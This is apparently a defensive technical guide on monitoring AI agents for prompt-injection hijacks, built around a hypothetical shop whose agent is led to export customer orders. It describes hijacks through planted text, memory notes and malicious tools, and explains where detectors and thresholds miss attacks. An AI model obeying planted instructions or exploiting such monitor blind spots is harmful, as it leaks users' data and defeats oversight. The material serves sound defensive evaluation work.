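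Checking only the risky calls reduces the delay. Claude Code's classifier checks actions such as running commands or fetching web pages, but not file reads or edits to files in the current project. The shop could do the same by checking only export_orders and send_reply. An ordinary session would then need one check. The shop could also hold any reply from a session with a high anomaly score until the second stage has finished.

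Google's service falls between these two extremes. It analyses sessions outside the running application, so it doesn't delay the request it examines. The application can retrieve the findings, compare their severity and probability with its own thresholds, and block later tool calls or halt a later turn. Suppose someone copies the catalogue in 120 calls at two seconds each, and a finding arrives after one minute. The application can still block the last 90 calls. The theft of the order table would probably be over before any finding arrived.

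False alarms add up when a check runs before every call. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 20 checked calls has about an 8% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. If each block ended the session, the agent would be unusable for long tasks. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually means one retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is available, the program stops.

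### Choosing a response

A monitor can respond to an alert in several ways, and responses that prevent more harm usually do more damage when the alert is false.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the session was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session | One weak signal | Almost nothing |
| Ask the user | The request is ambiguous and the user is trustworthy | An interruption |
| Withhold a tool | The task doesn't seem to need it | An employee has to finish the job |
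| End the session | Several signals agree | The user starts again |
| Revoke credentials | Other sessions may also be affected | The agent stops working for everyone |

Asking the user for approval often fails to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the results to justify making its classifier the default, and testers who aren't working on their own code have less reason to be careful. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that many don't read them.

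People scrutinize some approval requests more closely than others. For example, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A monitor should therefore request approval rarely and state what approving would do, such as "Send all 58,000 orders to this customer?" The request should go to an employee, since the customer may be the attacker.

The rule that an alert is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is at least F / (F + C) also applies to responses. Suppose an attack costs the shop $5,000. Withholding the export tool from a harmless session costs $10, because an employee has to send the file, so withholding it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is at least 0.2%. Revoking the agent's credentials for an hour disrupts about 400 sessions at $5 each, or $2,000 in total, so the chance of an attack must be at least 29%. The statistical pass alone has a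 precision of 8%, which justifies withholding the tool but not revoking the credentials. Adding a second stage would raise precision to 45% if its errors were independent of the first stage's, which would justify both responses, but only to 12% if the stages shared errors, which would still not justify revoking the credentials.

This calculation assumes that the response comes in time to prevent the whole loss. Revoking credentials makes sense only if ending one session wouldn't be enough, for instance because a poisoned tool affects every session. The shop should estimate the chance of an attack from its past reviews of similar alerts, not from the probability the detector assigns to a finding.

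### Containing an agent

When the evidence justifies taking an agent out of service, AWS recommends an automatic sequence:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity that holds its permissions.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

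Saving comes first because quarantining the agent can destroy evidence that exists only in its memory or unfinished work. The second step is necessary because someone could restart a stopped agent with the same identity and permissions. Denying all permissions without deleting the role also keeps the role available for the investigation. Without the third step, other workflows would call an agent that no longer responds, and their failures could spread.

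AWS wants the sequence to finish within minutes, because an agent can keep working for hours before someone quarantines it by hand. In Salt Security's survey, only 17.5% of companies could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly.

With AWS's steps in this order, the agent keeps its permissions while the software saves its state, and the shop's agent needed only seven seconds to send the link. The software should therefore block new tool calls first, which destroys no evidence, and then carry out the three steps.

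Revoking the role doesn't undo everything the attacker gained. A policy on an AWS role has no effect on passwords or keys for services outside AWS, so the builder needs a separate list of those. The download link also keeps working, but it leads to the shop's own site, so the shop can disable it. If the attacker hasn't yet fetched the file, disabling the link prevents the theft even after the session has ended. If the attacker planted a note in the agent's memory, someone has to delete it before the agent runs again, or the next session may repeat the export.

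AWS also recommends having a manual way to quarantine or restore an agent, and requiring more than one person to approve a restoration to guard against switching the agent back on too early. Teams should test the whole procedure every quarter, including whether the saved state is usable and whether dependent workflows switch to their fallback.

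## Testing a detector before relying on it

To set a threshold or decide when to revoke an agent's credentials, a builder needs to know what share of attacks the detector catches and what share of harmless sessions it flags. Published scores don't predict these rates well, because test data differ from live traffic in ways that usually favour the detector. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of several of these differences on one set of detectors.

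### Eleven published evaluations

An audit covered eleven evaluations of detectors for agent runs, including those of TraceAegis, Skynet, TrajAD and Zavrak's classifiers. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Six never tested the detector on data from a second source. Only Dang's study of an automaton included attackers who adapt to the detector.

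With so many attacks, even a program that flagged every session would look precise. Its precision would be 86% on RAS-Eval but only 0.1% in a shop where one session in a thousand is an attack. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed some studies.

### Two collections and six detectors

The researchers then ran their own tests on two collections. The first, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) made and describe in *AgentDrift*, covers e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote each run in full, including the labels.

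| Kind of run in AgentDrift | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | The agent completes a harmless task |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | A harmless task looks suspicious, such as forwarding a report to the company's own audit address |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads planted instructions and refuses them |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
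| Partial hijack | 1,500 | The agent obeys for one or two steps, then returns to its task |
| Delayed execution | 900 | The agent continues its task and slips in one hijacked step later |

The second collection consists of AgentDojo recordings of 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones. The researchers separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack failed.

Five of their detectors learned from labelled attacks:

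- a behaviour classifier that uses ten features, such as the length of the run and the size of the results;
- a combined classifier that adds the number of calls to each tool;
- a sequence network that reads the tools in order;
- a rebuilt version of the network that Pinjari designed for DriftNet, which also reads arguments and results;
- a word classifier that reads the full text of every step.

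The sixth was AlignmentCheck, which needs no training. The researchers ran it once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judging model and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They set the thresholds without using test data. For the trained detectors, they chose the score that 80% of the training attacks reached. For AlignmentCheck, they used Meta's published rule, which flags a run if the model flags any step in it.

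### When two sessions in a hundred are attacks

The next table shows what the results on AgentDrift would be if 2% of sessions were attacks. The harmless test runs included 600 ordinary runs and 225 hard negatives.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour classifier | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
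| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Word classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The combined classifier has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but among 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would catch about 15 of the attacks and raise about 188 false alerts. Its precision at this attack rate, averaged over all thresholds, is only 23%.

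The sequence network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but it flags less than a quarter as many harmless runs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no security team would use, so it can hide large differences at the threshold a team would choose. The sequence network caught 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%. That threshold was set using runs the network had already seen in training, and it missed its target even on new runs from the same collection.

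The combined classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among harmless sessions, the overall false-positive rate is

f = (1 − h) × 11.8% + h × 38.7%

The detector's precision is 11.7% if none of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, 7.6% if 27% are, as in the test set, and 3.9% if all are. A test without hard negatives would therefore have made the detector look about one and a half times as precise.

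The word classifier's perfect precision is uncertain. It flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.4% could also do that by luck. At that rate, precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and about 16% if 0.1% are. As a rule of thumb, if a detector flags none of n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no alerts.

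### Moving to another collection

The researchers then tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on the AgentDojo recordings and compared them with detectors of the same design trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour classifier | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined classifier | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
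| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

At its old threshold, the combined classifier flagged 22.4% of harmless recordings and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The word classifier, which was nearly perfect on AgentDrift, flagged no recordings. The control in the right-hand column shows that detectors of this kind can learn to separate hijacked from harmless runs in AgentDojo, so the low scores on the left can't be due simply to AgentDojo being too hard.

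The cause of the failure is unclear because the two collections differ in who made the runs, how the attacks work, what counts as a successful attack and which tools the agents have. The researchers tested only this pair of collections, and only in one direction. The recordings are also lopsided, because one model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked runs.

AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. The two versions are almost equally good at ranking runs, but they would produce very different alerts:

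| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Llama | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% (7% to 14%) |
| With Claude | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% (20% to 59%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Claude's is wide because its 3.8% false-positive rate comes from only about 15 of 392 harmless runs. With the same instructions, Claude flagged 31.3% of harmless runs in AgentDrift, so the false-positive rate in one collection is a poor guide to the rate in another. Claude also refused to answer 174 times, and each refusal counted as a flag. Without the refusals, the rate drops from 3.8% to 2.8%. A builder therefore has to decide in advance how the monitor should treat a check that returns no answer.

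Even the AUROC of 0.93 may be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have adjusted its instructions in response to the results. In that evaluation, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9% and the share of completed tasks from 47.7% to 43.1%. They counted a completed task as lost whenever AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged it, so it must have flagged about one in ten successful harmless runs. On Meta's own collection of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, it caught over 80% of attacks and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless runs. If it caught exactly 80% of attacks and flagged exactly 4% of harmless sessions, its precision would be 29% when 2% of sessions were attacks.

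### Shortcuts

A detector can do very well on one collection and fail on another if it has learned a shortcut, a clue that separates the two classes in the first collection but has nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Both collections contain such clues.

In AgentDrift, each kind of run follows its own template. The text "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary training runs but only 5% of attacked ones, and it was the word classifier's strongest indicator that a run was ordinary. Removing all digits barely changed the classifier's AUROC, because many other words in the templates give the same information.

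Other clues came from examples in the prompt for the model that wrote the runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 29% of the planted texts name an address at the same invented domain, and that 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. A detector could learn to treat the domain as a sign of an attack and the amount as a sign that a run is harmless.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that the way they scheduled the work had left a clue to which runs were attacked. Each run has an invented user with a name, a company and contacts. Several generation jobs started at the same time and drew their own sets of users, so in four of the five fields most users occur in only one kind of run. A simple program that guessed the most common kind of run for each user could tell attacked runs from the rest 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not attacked". For e-mail, where all kinds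 of run shared the same users, the program was right only 47.7% of the time. When they divided the data so that no user appeared in both training and test runs, they found no measurable drop in AUROC. Their detectors therefore probably did not rely on this clue, but another detector might.

AgentDojo has a simpler shortcut, because at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A program that only searched for these phrases would reach an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also occur in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the program would detect planted instructions but not whether the agent had followed them. AlignmentCheck, which doesn't read tool results, flagged only 21% of the failed attacks with Llama and 6% with Claude.

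A builder can look for shortcuts by running a deliberately crude detector, such as a word classifier, on the same test. If the crude detector does almost as well as the real one, the test is too easy. Attackers can also influence some of the features detectors use, so a good score on fixed attacks doesn't guarantee a good score against someone who knows the detector.

### What applies to a baseline of normal runs

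None of the six detectors learned from harmless sessions alone, so only some of these results apply to a session baseline.

Rare attacks lower precision for session-based detectors just as they do for other detectors, and hard negatives probably do too. TraceAegis, for example, had a precision of about 97% on the clinic agent, but half of its test traces were abnormal. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be 3% if one session in a thousand were an attack.

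The failure to transfer matters a great deal if a vendor supplies a detector trained on other companies' agents, but less if the monitor learns from the shop's own sessions. Thresholds don't transfer reliably either. Even for AlignmentCheck with Llama, the share of harmless AgentDojo runs flagged changed by more than six percentage points depending on which collection the researchers used to set the threshold.

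A careless test can make a baseline look better than it is, even though the baseline can't memorise attack phrases that weren't in its data. Suppose the shop's testers stage all their attacks from a new account on a Sunday night, using a version of the agent that customers don't have yet. The monitor may flag every one of these sessions because of the account, the hour or the version. The testers would record 100% recall without learning whether the monitor can detect a hijack.

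### How the division of the data changes the score

How a tester divides sessions between training and test data can also inflate a score. Zavrak measured this on RAS-Eval, where about 4,400 sessions share only 80 tasks. A random division puts almost every task in both sets, so a classifier can raise its score by recognising the task.

Zavrak compared this with a split that put all sessions of a task in the same set, with 70% of tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

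| What the classifier reads | AUROC, random division | AUROC, separate tasks | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the arguments and result length | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| The content of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

How much worse a detector performs on tasks absent from training depends on the data. Abbasi and colleagues found no measurable loss on such tasks in AgentDrift. All tasks in a field there share one set of tools, and nearly every task occurs in both harmless and attacked runs, so knowing the task reveals little about the label. A builder can't tell beforehand whether a detector will do worse on new tasks, so it's worth testing on both seen and unseen tasks and reporting the difference.

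A random division also flatters a baseline, because the measured false-positive rate comes out too low.

### A high score on the wrong test

A detector can also pass a test that has little to do with detection. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to recognise attacks in agents' traces. Training raised the model's accuracy from 43% to 74% on 70 multiple-choice questions about security.

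Del Rosario then gave the model 30 traces, half of them harmless, and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. It labelled none of the 30 traces benign. One of the harmless traces it labelled malicious showed an agent querying a database, making a PDF report and e-mailing it.

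The model labelled only 9 of the 15 real attacks malicious, a smaller share than it did of the harmless traces. With so few traces, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 38% and 88%, but the model couldn't tell attacks from harmless traces. Del Rosario attributes this to the training data, which was roughly 90% attack material. Telling the model that most company workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, changed none of the overall figures.

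The quiz tested the model's knowledge of security. Testing how it would treat ordinary work required harmless traces, and fifteen were enough to show that the model was unusable.

### A test procedure for the shop

A builder can test a session monitor in three stages, each of which supplies something the others can't.

| Stage | Sessions | What it measures | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
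| Replay | Recorded sessions from recent weeks | False alerts a day, by kind of session | Faults in live recording |
| Silent run | Live sessions, with no automatic response to alerts | The same, under real conditions | The share of attacks caught |
| Staged attacks | Attacks that the testers carry out themselves | The share caught, by kind of attack | How often real attacks happen |

Before starting, testers should write down what counts as an attack, how they will set the threshold and which results would keep the monitor from going live. Abbasi and colleagues similarly registered their predictions before running AlignmentCheck. They expected its precision at a 2% attack rate to be clearly below 50%. This held for Llama, but with Claude the interval on AgentDojo reached 59%, and they reported the prediction as not met.

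**Replay.** If the shop has 16 weeks of sessions, it can fit the baseline on the first eight, calibrate the threshold on the next four and replay the last four in order. Each of these periods includes at least one monthly export. Del Rosario also recommends separating the data by time, so that nothing from the test period can influence the training. The baseline must stay fixed during the replay, and the monitor may use only information that was available at the time. For example, the replayed data must leave out any fraud mark that staff added to an order later.

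The testers should then repeat the replay with one kind of request, such as returns, missing from both the training and calibration data. If the monitor flags 1% of all sessions but 40% of returns, the shop can expect a high rate of flags when it next gives the agent a new kind of work.

The next step is a **silent run**, in which the monitor scores live sessions for about four weeks while the fixed rules continue to protect dangerous tools. If the replay produced 100 alerts a day and the silent run produces 180, something in the live system differs from the records. For example, some events may arrive after the monitor has scored the session.

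At 100 alerts a day, four weeks produce 2,800 alerts, and reading them all would take 700 hours. Reading a random sample of 200 would take 50 hours. If 16 of those are real attacks, precision is about 8%, and probably between 5% and 13%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the attack rate. If reviewers find no attacks in the sample, precision is probably below 1.5%.

Reading a sample of the sessions that raised no alert won't reveal how many attacks the monitor misses. If it misses one attack among a day's 9,900 unflagged sessions, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including it.

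**Staged attacks.** The testers have to attack the agent themselves, in a copy of the shop with invented customers and outgoing mail that goes only to test addresses. Many attempts will fail because the agent ignores the planted text. When Meta ran the AgentDojo test, 17.6% of attacks succeeded against an agent without defences. At that rate, the shop needs about 170 attempts to get 30 hijacked sessions. The failed attempts are useful too, but the testers should report them separately, since a team may not want an alert about an attack that did no harm.

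The test attacks should vary in goal, wording and timing. A simple detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain built to check AgentDrift caught 88% of full hijacks, 23% of delayed ones and 8% of partial ones. A test with only full hijacks would not have shown how often the detector missed the other two kinds.

Testers should pair each attack with a harmless version, sent from the same account at the same time of day but without the planted text. If the monitor flags both, it's reacting to the way the testers staged the session. They should also send some harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a business customer's request for a year of orders.

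A person should check the labels. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked a language model to review their runs, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they looked suspicious. People who then read 1,200 runs in full, including 200 of the hard negatives, found 99.6% of the labels correct.

**Intervals.** If the monitor catches 27 of 30 hijacked sessions, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 98%. With 270 of 300, the interval narrows to between 86% and 93%, but only if the attacks are independent. Thirty versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. If n attacks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

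n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attacks. For 300 attacks in ten groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.3, that is only 31. Ten new kinds of attack therefore add more information than a hundred rewordings of an old one. Abbasi and colleagues allowed for the same problem by computing their AgentDojo intervals from 117 groups of runs that shared a task.

**Reporting the result.** Suppose the shop's false alerts break down as follows, at 10,000 sessions a day:

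| Harmless sessions | Share of traffic | Share flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer questions | 99.1% | 0.8% | 79 |
| Business customers' order lists | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| Employees' exports | 0.4% | 30% | 12 |

The overall false-positive rate is about 1%. With this rate and a recall of 90%, the shop can calculate precision for several attack rates. It can also calculate precision for a month when business customers ask for order lists more often.

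| Attack rate | Precision with the current mix | Precision if order lists rise to 3% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the uncertainty about recall leaves precision between about 7% and 9%. The attack rate affects precision far more, and the shop can estimate it from the silent run. If 8% of about 100 daily alerts are real and the monitor catches 90% of attacks, the shop gets about nine attacks a day. This estimate assumes that real attackers are about as easy to catch as the testers.

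## Keeping the baseline valid when normal use changes

A detector that passes its tests can become unreliable within weeks because its baseline describes past sessions, while normal sessions change with the agent's work. This change is called drift. It causes false alarms when harmless new sessions fall outside the baseline, and it can hide attacks if the monitor learns from new sessions too readily.

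### Causes of drift

The right response depends on the cause, and the trace alone often doesn't show it.

| Cause | Example in the shop | What changes in the traces | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users or tasks | The shop starts selling to schools | The mix of tasks, and later the sequences of calls | Sales and support records |
| New tools | The agent gets create_return | Tool names missing from the baseline | The agent's configuration |
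| A changed prompt (the developers' standing instructions) | The agent must search the help articles before every reply | One step in most sessions, from one moment on | Release history |
| A replaced model | The provider retires the old version | The number and order of calls, and the wording of arguments | The model version on each event |
| Seasons | Returns rise after Christmas | The mix of tasks, for a few weeks | The same weeks of last year |
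| The agent's memory | Notes about regular customers pile up | Gradual changes without any release | The record of memory writes |

Memory is the easiest cause to overlook. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that an agent that keeps information between sessions differs from week to week even when nobody has declared a change. The shop can check for this by sending the same test request to two copies of the agent, one with its notes and one without. If only the copy with notes shows the new behavior, someone should find out which session wrote them, because a planted note would have the same effect.

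A new model can change every session at once. In figures from Abbasi and colleagues, 77 of 132 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash (58%) on harmless AgentDojo tasks made fewer than two tool calls, compared with 159 of 496 runs (32%) with the four other models. A company that switched to Gemini could therefore see its share of very short sessions nearly double immediately, even though its users were asking for the same things. This evidence is indirect, since nobody replaced the model in a working agent, but it is still a good reason to treat a new model as a new agent and give it its own baseline.

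### When the agent gets new tools

Abbasi and colleagues also tested how unfamiliar tools affect a detector. They used their trained detectors and the AgentDrift runs, which contain 103 tools, and hid the names of a random share of the tools during the test. This lowered tool coverage, the share of tool calls whose tool the detector had seen in training. They changed nothing else, including the alarm thresholds.

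| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour classifier, which ignores tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence network went from best to worst, and at 10,000 harmless sessions a day, its false alerts would rise from 450 to 7,370. Performance drops well before every tool is new. When about half of the calls went to known tools, the combined classifier was already no better than the behaviour classifier.

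The cause is the single "unknown" marker that the sequence network uses for every unfamiliar tool. The network represents each familiar tool by a list of numbers, which training adjusts whenever the tool appears. The marker never appeared in training, so the network never learned how to react to it. In a related test that left an entire field of work out of training, this part of the network raised the scores of harmless runs by an average of 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to multiplying the odds of an attack by about 680.

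The combined classifier has a milder form of the same fault. It counts the calls to each known tool, so when all the tools are new, every count is zero. In the related test, those zeros multiplied its estimated odds of an attack by 5 to 7 for every run, harmless or not.

Training a second copy of the sequence network with dropout fixed most of this. Dropout replaced each tool name with the unknown marker 20% of the time, so the network learned to handle tools it couldn't identify. The second copy flagged between 5.3% and 7.0% of harmless runs at every level of coverage, and it performed as well as the original when all tools were known. However, dropout can't teach the network what a new tool does, and the second copy's AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, below that of the behaviour classifier.

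Hiding every name is an extreme test. In tests that left out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the combined classifier did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour classifier. It is therefore hard to predict how large the effect would be in another application.

A baseline of normal sessions flags new tools by design. In the shop's Markov model, the first create_return after read_order has a surprise of about 7.6, the same as the malicious export. To avoid this, the builder can sort tools into groups such as "reads one record", "changes one record" and "exports many records", and fit a second model to the groups. A new tool then starts with the history of its group, and a new export tool still gets a high surprise score. The shop should assign the groups itself, because an outside provider could describe an export tool as harmless.

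### Resetting the threshold restores only the number of alerts

The quickest remedy for a surge in false alarms is to raise the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues held out one of AgentDrift's five fields of work, including all its tools, and the combined classifier flagged between 50% and 72% of the harmless runs in the held-out field. They then used 200 unlabelled runs from that field to reset the threshold so that the detector would raise alerts at its former rate. On average, the share of harmless runs flagged dropped to between 22% and 31%.

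They calculated that if 2% of runs were attacks, the reset would reduce the sequence network's recall to between 12% and 27%. The alert volume would look normal again, but the detector would miss at least seven in ten attacks.

This happens because a threshold changes how many sessions raise an alert but not how the detector ranks them. Suppose the shop has ten attacks a day and can read 100 alerts. If drift pushes 3,000 harmless sessions about returns above most of the attacks, nearly all of the 100 highest-scoring sessions will be about returns. The team should therefore repeat its staged attacks after every reset. It should also use more than 200 sessions to set the threshold. With 200, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions will flag between about 0.2% and 2.4% of them nine times out of ten.

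Detectors without an untrained input need the same check. The researchers' rebuilt version of DriftNet reads tool names as text, so it gets some information from a new tool's name. But in three of the five left-out fields, it flagged between 4.6% and 10.6% of harmless runs, compared with 0.1% when all fields were familiar. In the other two, it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks.

### Measuring how much use has changed

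A team can often notice drift before the alerts pile up by comparing the current mix of tasks with the mix in the baseline. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose returns become more common in the shop:

| Task | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel questions | 70% | 50% | 0.07 |
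| Changes to an order | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Returns | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |

The contributions show that returns account for most of the shift.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both mixes with their average, here 60/20/20:

JS = ½ Σ old × ln(old / average) + ½ Σ new × ln(new / average)

The result is 0.035. It can't be compared directly with the PSI value, because PSI has no upper limit, while this version of Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

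PSI can't be calculated directly when a task is entirely new, because the task's old share is zero and the formula divides by it. Builders usually replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If a new task takes 5% of traffic away from parcel questions, PSI is about 0.20 with a minimum share of 0.1% and 0.31 with a minimum of 0.01%. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.018 and doesn't require a minimum share, so it is the better measure for tool names and other lists that keep growing.

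In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose applying Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which PSI sums in both directions, to recent windows of an agent's tool calls. They haven't yet tested their system empirically, so their paper gives no evidence of how early it would detect a change.

Small samples can produce a high PSI even when use hasn't changed. With three tasks and 50 sessions in each period, PSI exceeds roughly 0.24 one time in twenty by chance. With 2,800 sessions per period, the corresponding value is 0.004. The shop should therefore calculate PSI for pairs of past weeks in which nothing important changed, and investigate later values well above those.

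Daily tool coverage is also useful, as long as the team breaks it down by task. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 daily sessions handle returns and make six calls each, three of them to new tools, while the other sessions each make five calls to known tools. Overall coverage is 94%, but coverage among returns is only 50%.

As with the business customers' order lists, a change in the mix of tasks can by itself raise the number of false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of parcel questions, 1% of order changes and 4% of returns. The change in mix in the example above then raises the overall false-positive rate from 0.95% to 1.65%. Setting a separate threshold for each task, so that each has a 1% false-positive rate, would keep the overall rate at 1% whatever the mix.

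None of these measures shows whether a change is harmless. Returns could rise from 10% to 30% because of Christmas or because a fraud ring is testing the refund process, and PSI would be 0.29 either way. The measures also do not detect a small number of attacks, because ten sessions of an entirely new kind among 10,000 produce a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only about 0.0003.

### Finding out whether a change is harmless

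Websites posed the same problem long before agents did. For *Protecting a Moving Target* (2009), Maggi, Robertson and colleagues visited 2,264 public websites every hour from late January to mid-April 2009. The number of forms changed on 40.7% of the sites, and the number of input fields changed on 29.2%. A detector that has learned which requests visitors normally send can flag every visitor as an attacker when a site adds a form.

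Their solution updates the baseline using the website's own pages. If a time-zone field is added to a form, visitors who fill it in will send a time zone. The detector reads each page on its way to the visitor and updates only the part of the baseline that the new form affects. A request with a field that has not appeared on any page remains suspicious.

The researchers tested this on traffic from 823 web applications, which they altered to imitate software updates.

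| Imitated change | Anomalies | False alarms that remained |
|---|---|---|
| New sequences of pages | 6,749 | 0 |
| New fields | 6,750 | 0 |
| New kinds of values in existing fields | 5,785 | 4,821 |
| All changes | 19,284 | 4,821 |

The total fell by 75%. The method did poorly on new values because a page rarely lists everything a visitor may type into a field. The test was also easier than real updates would be, because the researchers changed the pages to match the requests.

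An agent's nearest equivalent to those pages is the list of tools and permitted arguments it receives. If create_return joins the list on Monday, the monitor should expect calls to it that day. But Maggi and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the application, and warn that the detector would otherwise learn malicious changes as normal. In the invoice case, a monitor that trusted the attacker's tool description could have accepted the extra argument that carried the stolen data. The company's own release history is safer to rely on, and a person should approve changes to outside tools.

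Approving a tool once isn't enough, because its provider can change its behaviour later. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such delayed attacks on agents built on six language models. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. Their system tries out tools before use, isolates them while they run and periodically compares their recorded behaviour with harmless examples. With it, the agents resisted 79% to 98% of the attacks on average, depending on the model. The experiment doesn't show how much the periodic comparison contributed.

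Release history needs careful interpretation too. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, a post for the security vendor ARMO, suggests asking three questions about a change:

- Does it coincide with a recorded release?
- Have other kinds of behaviour, such as the agent's use of credentials, stayed the same?
- Is the agent's use of computing resources still within its usual range?

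In one of Hirschberg's invented examples, an agent starts using a new access role two hours after a release. The team should investigate despite the timing, because the release changed only the prompt, and a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions. ARMO gives no figures on how often these questions lead to the right answer, but they take little effort to ask and keep teams from using a release to explain away every later change.

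If no record explains a change, people have to read some of the new sessions. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, designed a system called OWAD to keep that work small. It works in four steps:

1. It recalibrates the detector's scores, which often bunch together at one end of the scale.
2. It tests whether the old and new scores follow the same distribution. This step needs no labels.
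3. If they don't, it looks for a small set of records that reproduces the new distribution. It prefers old records, because people have already checked them, and asks people to label the new ones.
4. It updates the detector with the new records that people found harmless, while protecting the settings that still describe normal behaviour.

The table compares the total errors of OWAD and ordinary retraining over three successive test periods, using logs from a supercomputer. Each method updated the detector once and could use labels for at most 30% of the new data.

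| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 9,892 | 208 |
| Retraining on old and new data together | 9,384 | 293 |
| OWAD | 4,711 | 189 |

Retraining barely reduced false alarms and missed more anomalies. Han and colleagues explain that retraining keeps outdated behaviour in the training data. With every label available, it sometimes detected intruders in login records slightly better than OWAD, but it needed dozens of times as many labels.

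They also tried OWAD on logs from three devices in a power company's control system.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 without an update | Week 18 after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update, as OWAD found no shift |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

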